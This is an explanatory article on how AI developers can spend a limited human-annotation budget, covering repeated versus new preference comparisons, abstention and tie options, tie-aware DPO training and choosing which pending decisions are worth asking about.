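*Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* (Frazier and Powell, 2010) studies how to divide a limited number of measurements among several alternatives when choosing the best one. If many alternatives look identical at the start, it is often better to ignore some completely than to measure them all equally. A similar thing happens with four separate decisions, each like the one between A and B, when only four answers can be collected. Asking once about each decision is worth nothing, asking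 twice about two of them is worth 16.8 units, and asking four times about one is worth 13.7.

Frazier and Powell also show that the value becomes concave once there are enough measurements of each alternative, so the paradox matters most when the budget is small. The textbook *Optimal Learning* calls this shape an S-curve and covers a policy designed for it, KG(*), which scores a measurement by the highest average value that any number of repeats could achieve. For A and B, the highest average is 4.2 units per answer, reached with two answers. That is more than the 2 units needed to justify each answer, so the developer would start asking.

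### Repeats or new comparisons

Developers often want an average over many comparisons, such as how often users prefer a new model to the old one. In that case, they can use each extra answer to repeat a comparison or to add a new one.

Each comparison has its own true share of people who prefer the new model. Let *V*<sub>b</sub> be the variance of these shares between comparisons, and *V*<sub>w</sub> the average variance of single answers within a comparison. If the developer draws *m* comparisons at random and gets *k* answers to each, all from different people, the estimated average has variance

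$$\frac{1}{m}\left(V_b + \frac{V_w}{k}\right)$$

Repeats shrink only the second term, while new comparisons shrink both. However, a new comparison may also cost more. Let *c*<sub>new</sub> be the cost of preparing a comparison, which includes writing the prompt, running the models and checking the responses, and let *c*<sub>ans</sub> be the price of one answer. A budget *B* pays for *m* = *B*/(*c*<sub>new</sub> + *k* *c*<sub>ans</sub>) comparisons, so the variance becomes

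$$\frac{1}{B}\,\left(c_{\text{new}} + k\,c_{\text{ans}}\right)\left(V_b + \frac{V_w}{k}\right)$$

After multiplying out the brackets, only two terms depend on *k*. The term *k* *c*<sub>ans</sub>*V*<sub>b</sub> grows with *k*, because repeats use up money that could have paid for new comparisons. The term *c*<sub>new</sub>*V*<sub>w</sub>/*k* shrinks, because repeats get more out of each comparison that the developer has paid to prepare. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

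$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{new}}}{c_{\text{ans}}} \times \frac{V_w}{V_b}}$$

For example, suppose 72% of people prefer the new model on half of the comparisons, and 28% prefer it on the other half. *V*<sub>w</sub> is then about 0.20 and *V*<sub>b</sub> about 0.05, a ratio of about 4. If preparing a comparison costs the same as collecting an answer, the best number of answers per comparison is two. If preparing comparisons is free, the formula gives zero, which in practice means one answer per comparison. The table shows how much more the developer would have to spend to reach the same precision with a different number of answers per comparison.

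| Answers per comparison | Preparing a comparison costs as much as an answer | Comparisons are free |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% more | Best |
| 2 | Best | 20% more |
| 3 | 4% more | 40% more |
| 5 | 20% more | 80% more |

A number of answers close to the best one works nearly as well, so rough guesses at the variances are good enough. Since *k* must be a whole number, one answer is best whenever the quantity under the square root is below 2. With a variance ratio of 4, this holds when preparing a comparison costs less than half as much as an answer. Pairs of short machine-written responses usually meet this condition easily. Repeats make more sense when a comparison is expensive to prepare, such as when a doctor has to write a medical case. If each case costs $80 and each answer costs $20, a variance ratio of 4 gives four answers per case.

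The formula assumes that every answer comes from a different person. If a small group answers everything, their individual leanings add another source of error. Suppose annotators vary in how much they favour the new model, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With five annotators, the average will typically be off by 4.5 points, however many comparisons they answer. Only more annotators can reduce this error, though they don't have to answer the same comparisons.

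In reward-model training, the selection rule can choose between repeats and new comparisons. In the earlier example of D-optimal design, the pair that differed in accuracy had a gain of 0.148, and the pair that differed in warmth had a gain of 0.010. After one answer on accuracy, repeating that pair would have a gain of about 0.129, so the rule would select it again unless the pool contained a pair with a higher gain. Experiments that reuse old data with one stored answer per pair can't collect fresh repeats, because asking again would return the same answer. *Understanding Uncertainty Sampling via Equivalent Loss* (2023) draws this distinction and notes that fresh repeats can reduce the part of a model's error caused by noisy labels. The developer has to weigh that benefit against labelling a larger number of different items.

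### What happened when researchers tried both

Machine-learning researchers have studied the same trade-off for ordinary labels, such as what a photo contains. In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) found that when preparing items costs something, simply labelling every item several times can be considerably better than labelling each one once. They also found that relabelling a carefully chosen set of items is generally better than relabelling all of them.

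Ipeirotis and colleagues showed in 2014 that repeats help only if workers' accuracy is below a threshold, as Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) recount in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*. Also in 2014, Lin, Mausam and Weld argued that whether repeats help also depends on how complex a pattern the classifier can learn.

Khetan and colleagues studied the case where unlabelled examples are free. In their theory, one label per example is best if workers are at least 82.5% accurate and the budget is large. The threshold comes from an upper bound on the error, so it is probably stricter than necessary. One label per photo also gave the best results in a simulation with photos of ten kinds of object, although average accuracy was only 28% because a fifth of the workers were always right and the rest guessed at random.

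This worked because their algorithm could identify reliable workers without repeated labels. It trained a model on the labels, compared each worker's labels with the model's predictions, gave unreliable workers less weight and trained again. A standard method, which estimates workers' reliability by comparing them with one another, did better with five labels per photo than with one. Khetan and colleagues' algorithm also did best with single labels on a budget of 35,000 real annotations of everyday scenes.

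Applying this algorithm unchanged to preferences would be risky. Someone who often disagrees with the model about what is in a photo is probably careless, but someone who often disagrees about which response is better may be careless or may have unusual tastes. The algorithm would give them less weight either way. Repeating some comparisons with the same person would help distinguish carelessness from unusual tastes, since a person with unusual tastes should give the same answers again.

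Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, studied conversations that several people had labelled for emotion, which is a matter of judgement but not of preference. They hid one annotator's label, predicted it from the others' labels for the same remark, and measured how much each of these labels reduced the logarithmic penalty on the prediction.

| Dataset | Reduction from the first label | Further reduction from the second |
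|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 0.583 | 0.221 |
| M3ED | 0.578 | 0.184 |
| EmoWOZ | 0.180 | 0.069 |

The second label was worth only 32–38% as much as the first. Wen and colleagues also compared spreading a fixed budget of labels evenly over the remarks with collecting three labels for some remarks and none for the rest. Spreading them evenly did better in all 15 combinations of dataset and budget, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. This test measured how well the labels on one remark predicted the labels on the next. Because it compared even spreading with an extreme alternative, it doesn't rule out that a few well-chosen repeats could be useful.

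A learned rule for choosing which remarks should get more labels beat spreading the labels evenly at every budget on IEMOCAP and M3ED. The rule didn't help on EmoWOZ, because the available features hardly predicted where extra labels would be useful. Simpler rules based on the model's uncertainty gave no consistent benefit. Following Sheng and colleagues' advice to choose repeats carefully therefore requires some way to predict which ones will help.

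### When a comparison needs many answers

The formula for *k* doesn't apply if the decision concerns one specific comparison. The developer choosing between A and B can't replace a repeat with a question about two other behaviours unless the answer also gives information about A and B. For a decision like this, the EVSI should determine the number of answers, as in the A-or-B table.

The formula also fails when the developer wants to measure disagreement, for example to find topics on which a model should present several views. If each comparison has one answer and 60% of the answers favour the new model, people might be split 60 to 40 on every comparison, or they might be unanimous on every comparison and favour the new model on 60% of them. Two answers per comparison are enough to distinguish these cases across the dataset, but measuring the split on each comparison takes many more. If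 the true split is 60 to 40, ten answers give a typical error of 15 percentage points, and a hundred give 5.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, studied how many answers an evaluation needs to tell two models apart. They used ratings from real datasets, including DICES, in which 123 people judged the safety of the same 350 conversations, and a set of social media comments rated for toxicity. They then simulated two models. One reproduced the raters' pattern of answers, and the other did the same but with 30% of its answers changed at random. They looked for the smallest number of answers that gave a statistically significant difference between the two, first ignoring which rater gave each answer and then accounting for it.

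| Dataset and measure | Smallest budget, ignoring raters | Answers per item | Smallest budget, tracking raters | Answers per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, error in the predicted split | 1,000 | 40 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Toxicity, error in the predicted split | 500 | 9 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Toxicity, accuracy on the most common answer | 500 | 1 | 2,500 | 1 |

The evaluation looked less certain when the researchers tracked which rater gave each answer, because someone who is strict about one comment is often strict about others. Evaluations that treat every answer as independent can therefore be overconfident. The best number of answers per item also depended on the measure. For toxicity, one answer per comment was enough to compare the models on the most common answer, but comparing them on the full distribution of answers took 20. The pattern differs between datasets, and on DICES even comparing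 models on the most common answer took 40 ratings per conversation.

A developer shouldn't directly copy the figure of 100 answers per item. It was the largest number Pandita and colleagues tried, so the best number could be higher. But at 100 answers per item, a budget of 1,000 answers covers only ten conversations. That matters less in the simulation, where the weaker model makes random errors on every kind of item. A real model may fail only on certain topics, which ten conversations could easily miss.

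A related question is whether to collect many answers from each of a few judges or fewer from each of many. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this with language models as the judges. They extended the Bradley–Terry model by multiplying the score gap by a number for each judge, which is higher for judges that respond more sharply to differences in quality. In one pool of eight judges, this number ranged from 0.05 to 3.5. With a score gap of one point, the least discriminating judge would pick the better response 51% of the time, and the most discriminating 97%.

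The researchers had 18 judges compare responses from 45 models, then took samples with 4, 8, 12 or 16 judges and various total numbers of comparisons. For the same number of comparisons, samples with more judges gave scores closer to those from the full dataset, but this advantage shrank as the number of comparisons grew. Part of the advantage comes from the test's design, because a sample with 16 of the 18 judges resembles the full panel more than a sample with four does. Allowing for differences between judges helped most when there were few judges or comparisons.

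In simulations where the true scores were known, treating all judges as equally good biased the estimates. More comparisons narrowed the confidence intervals without removing the bias, so the intervals contained the true scores less often.

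## When to let people answer "no preference" or "cannot decide"

Asking the same question again can reveal that someone has no firm preference, but letting them say so the first time takes fewer questions. An abstention is any answer that doesn't choose one of the options. Whether a survey allows abstentions can affect which option appears to win.

*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical vote between options X and Y. When all 16 voters have to choose, X wins by 10 votes to 6. When they may abstain, 7 do, and Y wins by 5 votes to 4. If the other nine voted the same way both times, six of the abstainers lean towards X and one leans towards Y.

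The better option then depends on how much those leanings matter. Suppose getting the preferred option is worth 1 unit to a voter who made a choice and *g* units to an abstainer. X is worth 4 + 6*g* in total and Y is worth 5 + *g*, so X is better only if *g* is above 0.2. Only the vote with abstentions shows that somebody needs to find out what the seven abstainers meant.

### Four reasons to abstain

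| Reason | Example | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Two recipes list the same steps in slightly different words | Use whichever response is cheaper, and stop asking |
| Conflict | One answer about a diagnosis is more complete, and the other is kinder | Look for a response that is both, or let users choose |
| Ignorance | An annotator who can't program compares two pieces of code | Ask a programmer, or show the annotator test results |
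| Avoiding effort | A tired annotator skips two 2,000-word essays | Treat the answer as missing, and make the task easier or pay more for it |

Of these, only indifference is good evidence that a wrong choice would matter little. Indifference and conflict are easy to confuse because neither option is clearly ahead in either case, but changing circumstances can break a tie that comes from conflict. In the earlier example, the more accurate model X ties with the warmer model Y if accuracy has a weight of 0.6. If accuracy has a weight of 0.8 for the user's next task, X leads by 2 points, while two nearly identical models would still be nearly tied. Learning more about the weight can therefore be valuable when someone is in conflict, but not when they are indifferent.

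One way to tell indifference from indecision is to improve one option slightly and ask again. Someone who was indifferent should now prefer the improved option, but someone who was conflicted often still can't decide.

### Two models of ties

The Bradley–Terry model does not include abstentions. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes two extensions that add a tie as a third answer. Both depend only on the utility gap *g* = *r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub> and a parameter ν that controls how common ties are.

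Rao and Kupper proposed the first in 1967. They reasoned that people perceive the gap with some error, and declare a tie if the gap they perceive is below a threshold, which equals ln ν. This gives

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+\nu e^{-g}} \qquad P(B) = \frac{1}{1+\nu e^{g}} \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (\nu^2-1)\,P(A)\,P(B)$$

With ν = 1 the threshold is zero, nobody declares a tie, and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

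Davidson's model, from 1970, starts from a different requirement. The odds of choosing A over B should be the same whether or not people can declare a tie, so

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{g/2}}{e^{g/2}+e^{-g/2}+2\nu} \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu}{e^{g/2}+e^{-g/2}+2\nu}$$

Here ν = 0 gives the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose the gap is ln 2, or about 0.69, so that a forced choice favours A by 2 to 1. With ν = 2, the Rao–Kupper model gives A 50%, B 20% and a tie 30%. The odds of A over B among the people who choose are 2.5 to 1, because people choose only when the gap they perceive passes the threshold. With ν = 0.5, Davidson's model gives A 45%, B 23% and a tie 32%, and the odds stay at 2 to 1.

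Whether a developer can safely discard ties therefore depends on the model. Fitting Bradley–Terry to the remaining answers gives the right gap under Davidson's model, but under Rao and Kupper's it gives an estimate of ln 2.5, or 0.92, which is about a third too high.

### What a tie is worth

To find the Fisher information in one answer, take each possible answer, square the rate at which its probability changes with the gap, divide by the probability, and add up the results. In the Rao–Kupper example, the rates are 0.25 for A, −0.16 for B and −0.09 for a tie, so the information is

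$$\frac{0.25^2}{0.5} + \frac{0.16^2}{0.2} + \frac{0.09^2}{0.3} = 0.280$$

A forced choice with the same gap yields 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.222. If the developer allows ties but discards them, and models the remaining answers correctly, each question yields 0.241 on average. Recording and using ties gives 26% more information per question than forcing a choice, so it is worthwhile if it raises the cost per question by less than about 26%.

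The same calculation for other gaps, still with ν = 2, shows when ties are most useful.

| Utility gap | Forced choice | Ties dropped | Ties used | Largest cost increase worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.296 | 0.296 | 19% |
| 0.69 | 0.222 | 0.241 | 0.280 | 26% |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.027 | 0.083 | 83% |

When the options are equally good, the benefit of allowing ties comes entirely from the people who still choose, because their answers reflect a larger perceived gap than forced answers do. When one option is far ahead, ties are rare and therefore informative. Dropping them is then worse than forcing a choice, because it discards much of the evidence against an even larger gap.

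These figures assume that people behave as Rao and Kupper describe, and that they would follow the Bradley–Terry model if they had to choose.

### What people do when they can toss a coin

McElfresh and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. One group of 60 had to choose a patient. Another group of 62 could also answer that a coin flip should decide. Each person answered 15 questions, and the second group chose the coin flip in 275 of its 930 answers. For each question, the researchers identified the patient with more votes, here called the favourite.

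| Group and way of counting | Share of votes for the favourites |
|---|---|
| Forced choice | 83% |
| Coin flip allowed, coin flips dropped | 89% |
| Coin flip allowed, half a vote to each patient | 77% |

Neither way of handling the coin flips reproduced the forced-choice results, and both differences were statistically significant. If the two groups had similar views, about 71% of the coin flips would have become votes for the favourite under a forced choice, so people who wanted a coin flip were often leaning one way.

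The result is a rough test of the two tie models. If we treat all 15 questions as a single pair, Davidson's model predicts 89% for the forced group, the same figure we get by dropping the coin flips. The Rao–Kupper model, fitted to the answers of the group that could choose a coin flip, predicts 81%, much closer to the actual 83%. Pooling the questions distorts the comparison somewhat, because questions with more coin flips count for less once the flips are dropped. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that dropping ties is harmless.

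A threshold can't explain every tie, however. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. When people had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most flipped a coin when that was an option. Under the Rao–Kupper model, a nearly unanimous forced choice means a large gap between the options, which should produce few ties unless the threshold is very high. A more natural explanation is that people noticed the difference but didn't think it should decide who gets a kidney. A system trained on the forced answers could learn to penalise the fourth drink heavily.

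In a second study, 132 people each answered 40 such questions, with the coin flip available. For the 106 people who chose the coin flip at least once, the researchers compared several models that explain indecision in different ways. They fitted each model to half of a person's answers and tested it on the other half.

| When the model predicts a coin flip | People for whom it predicted best |
|---|---|
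| The patients' utilities are close | 29 |
| Both patients have high utility | 22 |
| The patients' utilities are far apart | 11 |
| Both patients have low utility | 8 |
| Neither patient is better on every feature | 0 |

A neural network predicted best for another 30 people, though it doesn't explain their answers, and simple baselines predicted best for the remaining 6. No single model fits everyone, so a developer shouldn't assume that an abstention means a near-tie. The last row is evidence against the strictest account of conflict, in which people choose only when one option is better on every feature. It doesn't rule out milder versions, in which people can accept some trade-offs but not others. The ranking of the models is also uncertain, because there were only 20 answers to fit each person.

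Interviews give more direct evidence of conflict. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) reanalysed 20 interviews in which people each talked through three decisions about who should receive a kidney. They found signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or describing the choice as difficult, in 18 of the 20. One participant, choosing between a parent who would live 10 more years and a patient without dependants who would live 20, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

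### A model with four answers

In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let people answer "incomparable" when objectives conflict. Someone comparing two drives by a self-driving car, for example, can prefer either one, call them equivalent or call them incomparable.

The model assumes that each option has a separate utility for each of *d* objectives, such as speed and safety. Let δ be the list of differences between the two options, one per objective. Each answer gets a score:

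$$h_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i \qquad h_B = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i \qquad h_{\text{equal}} = \alpha \qquad h_{\text{incomparable}} = \gamma\sqrt{d}\;\text{std}(\delta) + \beta$$

The probability of an answer is *e* raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all four answers. The standard deviation, std(δ), is large when one option is far ahead on one objective and far behind on another. α and β set how readily the person calls options equivalent or incomparable, and γ sets how sensitive the person is to conflict between objectives. With one objective and no "incomparable" answer, the model becomes Davidson's.

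Here are its predictions for two objectives, with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 1.

| A's lead in speed | A's lead in safety | A | B | Equivalent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| 2 | −2 | 5% | 5% | 13% | 78% |
| 2 | 2 | 66% | 1% | 24% | 9% |
| 5 | 1 | 51% | 0% | 7% | 43% |

A model that uses only the total gap can't distinguish the first two rows, because the total is zero in both. The last row shows a weakness of the formula. Option A is better on both objectives, so there is nothing to trade off, but the formula still predicts that 43% of answers will be "incomparable" because A's lead is larger on one objective than on the other.

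The extra answer also makes the model harder to fit. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with the behaviour they want can have a convex training loss when there are two or more objectives. Training can therefore get stuck at a suboptimal solution. Their bound on the resulting error includes a term that grows with the share of incomparable answers and doesn't shrink with more data.

Even perfect data would identify only the total utility of each option when there are three or more objectives. With two objectives, the answers also identify the separate utilities, except for which objective is which and the scale of the conflict between them. With three or more, infinitely many sets of separate utilities fit the data equally well, so the answers can show that there is a conflict but not what it is. A developer who needs to know has to ask people for their reasons.

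Drago and colleagues note that people may also find options incomparable because the request is ambiguous or information is missing. Their model covers only conflict, so it would wrongly treat an abstention from an annotator who can't judge code as a sign of conflict. They illustrate the model with a simulated grid world rather than answers from people.

### Learning from reported indecision

Flanigan and Si measured how much a learner could gain from abstentions, using simulated people. Their model of conflict adds up the evidence for each option separately. Each feature has a weight, and the weights sum to one. The support for A, *s*<sub>A</sub>, is the weighted sum of its leads on the features where it is ahead, and *s*<sub>B</sub> is the same for B. The person is

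- indifferent if *s*<sub>A</sub> + *s*<sub>B</sub> is below a threshold τ<sub>r</sub>;
- in conflict if the total passes that threshold but the difference between *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub> is less than a fraction τ<sub>κ</sub> of it;
- able to choose otherwise.

Suppose accuracy and warmth each have a weight of 0.5 and both thresholds are 0.25. If A leads by 0.8 on accuracy and trails by 0.8 on warmth, each option has support of 0.4, and the person is in conflict. If both gaps are 0.1, total support is only 0.1, and the person is indifferent. An option that is ahead on every feature never causes conflict, which avoids the problem in the last row of the table above.

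Each simulated decision was a choice among five candidates described by five features. The researchers drew 40 sets of weights at random. For each set, the learner used BALD to choose which pairs of candidates to ask about, then used the estimated weights to pick the best of five.

They first tested what happens when undecided people have to choose. The learner was based on the Bradley–Terry model, but undecided people answered in one of three other ways. Average regret is a share of the typical gap between the best and worst candidates. Worst-case regret is the largest loss on any possible set of five candidates, as a share of the largest possible gap.

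| What undecided people did | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Chose at random | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed the most important feature that favoured either candidate | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Random answers did little harm on average because the errors didn't push the weights in any particular direction. Picking candidates similar to the person answering did more harm, because it pulled the estimated weights towards that person's own features in 35 of the 40 runs. The average harm is low enough in both cases that forcing a choice may be acceptable for a model that makes many small decisions. The worst cases matter more when a single mistake is serious, but they come from a search over every possible set of candidates and might never occur in practice.

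In a second test, people could say they were undecided. Flanigan and Si compared this setup with an ideal forced choice, in which everyone followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and with a learner that dropped the abstentions. The figures are average regret after 25 questions.

| Method | Both thresholds 0.4 | Both thresholds 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal forced choice | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Abstentions dropped | 1.8% | 5.4% |
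| Abstentions used | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Using the abstentions also improved the estimates of the weights. After 100 questions with thresholds of 0.4, the total error across the five weights was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for ideal forced choice and 0.34 when the learner dropped abstentions. The advantage hardly changed when the learner also had to estimate the thresholds. Ideal forced choice did better only at the highest thresholds, where people were undecided about most questions.

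The drop from 1.2% to 0.03% is about a 40-fold reduction, but it saves only about 1.2% of the range between the best and worst candidates. Whether that justifies changing a survey depends on the stakes and the number of decisions.

The simulation probably also overstates how fast a learner would improve with real people. Choices between candidates were noisy, but a simulated person always reported indifference when the total support was below the threshold and never otherwise, so each report gave the learner an exact fact about the weights. In the Rao–Kupper example, where ties are as noisy as the other answers, the gain was much smaller, at 26% more information per question. Flanigan and Si also caution that they chose the questions actively, and that randomly chosen questions might produce fewer useful abstentions.

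Some preferences don't show up in answers about single cases, even when people can answer "no preference" or "cannot decide". Flanigan and Si imagine someone who cares mostly about sharing benefits equally between two people and slightly about favouring the one who is a relative. In any one decision, equality favours neither person, because it depends on who benefits from the other decisions. The answers therefore reflect only the slight preference for the relative, and a policy learned from them gives the relative everything. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people directly what they want the whole policy to achieve and using their replies to interpret their comparisons.

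### Why indifference and conflict need different actions

In the simulations, a single "undecided" button worked almost as well as separate buttons for indifference and conflict. A developer who only wants to estimate weights can therefore use the single button.

Separate buttons are more useful when the answers will guide a decision directly. Imagine that 20% of users prefer concise responses, 20% prefer detailed ones and 60% abstain. If the abstainers are indifferent, the team can choose the cheaper style, and at most 20% of users will get a style they like less. If the abstainers are torn because they want brevity for simple questions and detail for hard ones, either default will often disappoint them. The team should then consider letting users set the length or training the model to adapt it to the question. A forced choice might produce an even split in both cases.

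Flanigan and Si make a similar point about whole policies. If people's priorities can be judged case by case, being undecided about a single comparison is the same as being undecided between two policies that differ only in that case. Where people are indifferent, a developer can then compromise, for example to satisfy another group, without choosing a policy these people like less. Where they are conflicted, any policy will involve a difficult trade-off that the developer should explain.

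One low-effort approach is to start with a single button for both answers and ask for a reason only when someone uses it on a comparison that could affect the decision. The follow-up can also offer "I don't know enough to judge", which would otherwise look like conflict.

### Training a policy on ties

Developers who use DPO often discard ties because the method requires a winner and a loser in every pair. Chen and colleagues tested whether this is necessary by replacing the Bradley–Terry model inside DPO with the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models. They set each model's tie parameter, ν, so that equally good responses tie half the time. Training on a pair with a winner still pushes the two responses' implied rewards apart, while training on a tie pulls them together.

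The researchers used two translation tasks and one summarisation task. For translation, a model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic quality measure scored them. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations made a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores made a tied pair.

Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better response as the winner, made the policies worse. Policies trained with either tie model performed about as well as those trained on clear pairs alone, stayed closer to the starting policy, and were better at recognising ties. On new translation pairs, half of them tied, the policy trained with the Rao–Kupper model classified 73% correctly. The policy trained with ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone classified 60% correctly and recognised only a third of the ties.

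Flanigan and Si report that Liu and others, who applied tie models to language-model alignment in 2024, also found that ignoring ties makes learning worse. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, though, ties mainly reduced drift and didn't raise the best performance. A developer can also reduce drift by raising β, but the tie models did better than ordinary DPO at the same amount of drift.

These ties were pairs with nearly equal scores from an automatic measure or, in the summarisation task, from an earlier DPO model. No person declared them ties. They are a reasonable stand-in for indifference but not for conflict. For a tied pair, the ideal DPO policy produces the two responses in the same proportion as the starting policy. This is harmless if people don't mind which response they get, but if they are in conflict, it leaves a difficult trade-off to the starting policy.

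Developers who use language models as judges may get few abstentions to train on. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave several models the kidney questions with a coin-flip option, which the models used far less often than people did. Changing the option to "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" affected some models, but abstentions remained rare. Newer models may behave differently.

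The researchers then fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 human answers, some of which were coin flips. The models began to abstain, but often on the wrong questions. Over 60% of their abstentions were on questions where the person had made a choice, and they failed to abstain on more than 75% of the questions where the person had abstained. A judge can therefore abstain at a realistic overall rate and still be a poor guide to which comparisons people find difficult.

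### When people abstain to save effort

The main objection to an abstention button is that people will press it to avoid thinking. Market researchers have long faced this problem with the no-choice option, or "none of these", in conjoint surveys. The option makes a survey more like real shopping and shows how many people would buy any of the products. But *The no-choice option and dual response choice designs* (Brazell, Diener and colleagues, 2006) points out that respondents who select it reveal nothing about which product they prefer.

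When people opt out often, it is hard to tell why. Veldwijk, Lambooij and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments*, surveyed 781 Dutch patients with type 2 diabetes about lifestyle programmes. Each patient answered nine questions with an opt-out and nine without. When they could opt out, 21.4% did so every time. Some of these patients may have wanted no programme at all, while others may have wanted to finish quickly. *Preferences and Willingness to Pay for Health App Assessments* (2025) gives saving effort and avoiding difficult choices as reasons people opt out.

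The harm done by people who press "no preference" without reading the responses depends on what they would do without the button. In the Rao–Kupper example, suppose 20% of people do this. If the developer can estimate this rate and allow for it, the information per question falls from 0.280 to 0.214. A forced choice would yield 0.222 if everyone answered carefully, but only 0.136 if the same 20% chose at random. In the second case the button helps, because it keeps most of the careless answers separate from the real choices.

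A high rate of ties doesn't prove that people overuse the option either. Under the Rao–Kupper model, answers comparing two equally good responses are most informative when a third of them are ties, and allowing ties is more informative than forcing a choice until ties reach about 62%.

The usual remedy in conjoint surveys is a dual-response question. Respondents first choose between the products, then say whether they would buy the one they picked. They can't skip the comparison, and the researcher learns about the products' relative and absolute appeal. *Methodology to derive preference for health screening programmes using discrete choice experiments* (2022) strongly recommends this format for surveys that offer an opt-out, because it may stop large numbers of people from avoiding the trade-offs.

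A developer could adapt it by asking annotators which response is better and then whether the difference matters. In the Rao–Kupper example, this yields 0.287 per comparison, assuming that the second answer shows whether the perceived gap passes the threshold. That is only 2% more than a single question with a tie option yields, so the extra question is mainly useful for discouraging skipping. People who are in conflict still have to choose, but the developer knows from their second answer not to read too much into that choice.

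The wording of the second question affects what it measures. Hung, Liu and colleagues, in *Dual Response in Conjoint Analysis*, found that respondents considered their budget when deciding whether to buy, but not when choosing between products. For AI responses, "Does the difference matter?" measures the strength of a preference, while "Is this response good enough to use?" measures absolute quality and can reveal that both responses are bad.

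*Improving Patient Preference Elicitation by Applying Concepts From the Consumer Research Field* (2020) describes a concern that, in dual response, respondents will decline to buy more often when the second question immediately follows the first. One suggestion is to ask the two kinds of question at separate times. Annotators could do all the comparisons first and return to the chosen responses later, though they would have to read them again.

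An abstention option may influence the answers even if nobody selects it. Parker and Schrift (2011) argue in *Rejectable Choice Sets* that merely offering a no-choice option changes how consumers decide. If a developer adds an abstention button partway through a project, the choices collected before and after may not be comparable.

A developer can test whether the button is useful by running a small trial that randomly assigns annotators to forms with and without it. The trial can include a few comparisons with an obvious winner and a few with almost identical responses. The button is meant for the near-identical responses, so frequent abstentions when there is an obvious winner suggest that people are skipping. If the two forms lead to the same decision and the abstentions don't suggest a better decision, the developer can use whichever form costs less.

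## Planning one budget across several decisions

A developer usually has several decisions pending and a single annotation budget, so an answer bought for one decision leaves less money for the others. The developer can compare the decisions before writing any questions:

1. List the pending decisions. For each one, write down the current choice, the chance that it is wrong and the loss if it is.
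2. Multiply the chance by the loss. With two options, this is the EVPI.
3. Work out the cheapest set of answers that could change the choice. If it costs more than the EVPI, drop the decision.
4. For each remaining decision, compare new comparisons, repeats and an abstention option by their value per unit of cost.
5. Buy the best of these, update the chances and go through the list again.

### Three decisions

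Suppose answers are 70% accurate and each one uses 2 units of the budget. The developer has to choose between behaviours A and B, decide whether to keep a safety rule, and pick one of two greetings.

| Decision | Chance the current choice is wrong | Loss if wrong | EVPI | Cheapest answers that could change it | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 30% | 100 | 30 | 2 answers, 4 units | Yes |
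| Safety rule | 1% | 500 | 5 | 6 answers, 12 units | No |
| Greeting | 45% | 4 | 1.8 | 1 answer, 2 units | No |

The greeting is the most uncertain decision and the safety rule has the most at stake, but neither gets any of the query budget. Even a perfect answer about the greeting would be worth less than the budget needed to get an ordinary one.

It is less obvious that the developer should buy no answers about the safety rule, because its EVPI would cover the price of two. But the odds in favour of the current choice are 99 to 1, and each contrary answer only divides them by 7/3. After five contrary answers the odds are still 1.4 to 1 in favour, so it takes six to reverse the choice. All six would be contrary only about once in 500 attempts, and buying six is worth only 0.23 units. The developer could save money by stopping as soon as the answers no longer pointed towards a change, but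 even the best such plan would lose about 1.7 units on average.

This result depends heavily on the developer's 99% confidence. If the developer should be only 95% sure, the EVPI is 25, four contrary answers are enough to reverse the choice, and a plan that can stop early gains about 9 units after costs. An overconfident developer will therefore drop decisions that are worth asking about. Redoing the table with a lower confidence level is worthwhile wherever the loss is large.

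### What to buy for A or B

The developer can now compare several ways to learn about A and B. Suppose a clearer pair of responses would raise accuracy to 80% but cost 2 units to prepare. Suppose also that annotators are 70% accurate because 40% of them know which behaviour is better and the other 60% guess. If everyone who would have guessed pressed a "can't tell" button instead, the remaining answers would all be correct. Adding the button would raise the cost of a question to 2.5 units because annotators would take longer to choose.

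| Purchase | Cost | Value | Value per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two answers to the same comparison | 4 | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| Four answers to the same comparison | 8 | 13.7 | 1.7 |
| One answer to a clearer comparison | 4 | 10 | 2.5 |
| One question with a "can't tell" button | 2.5 | 12 | 4.8 |

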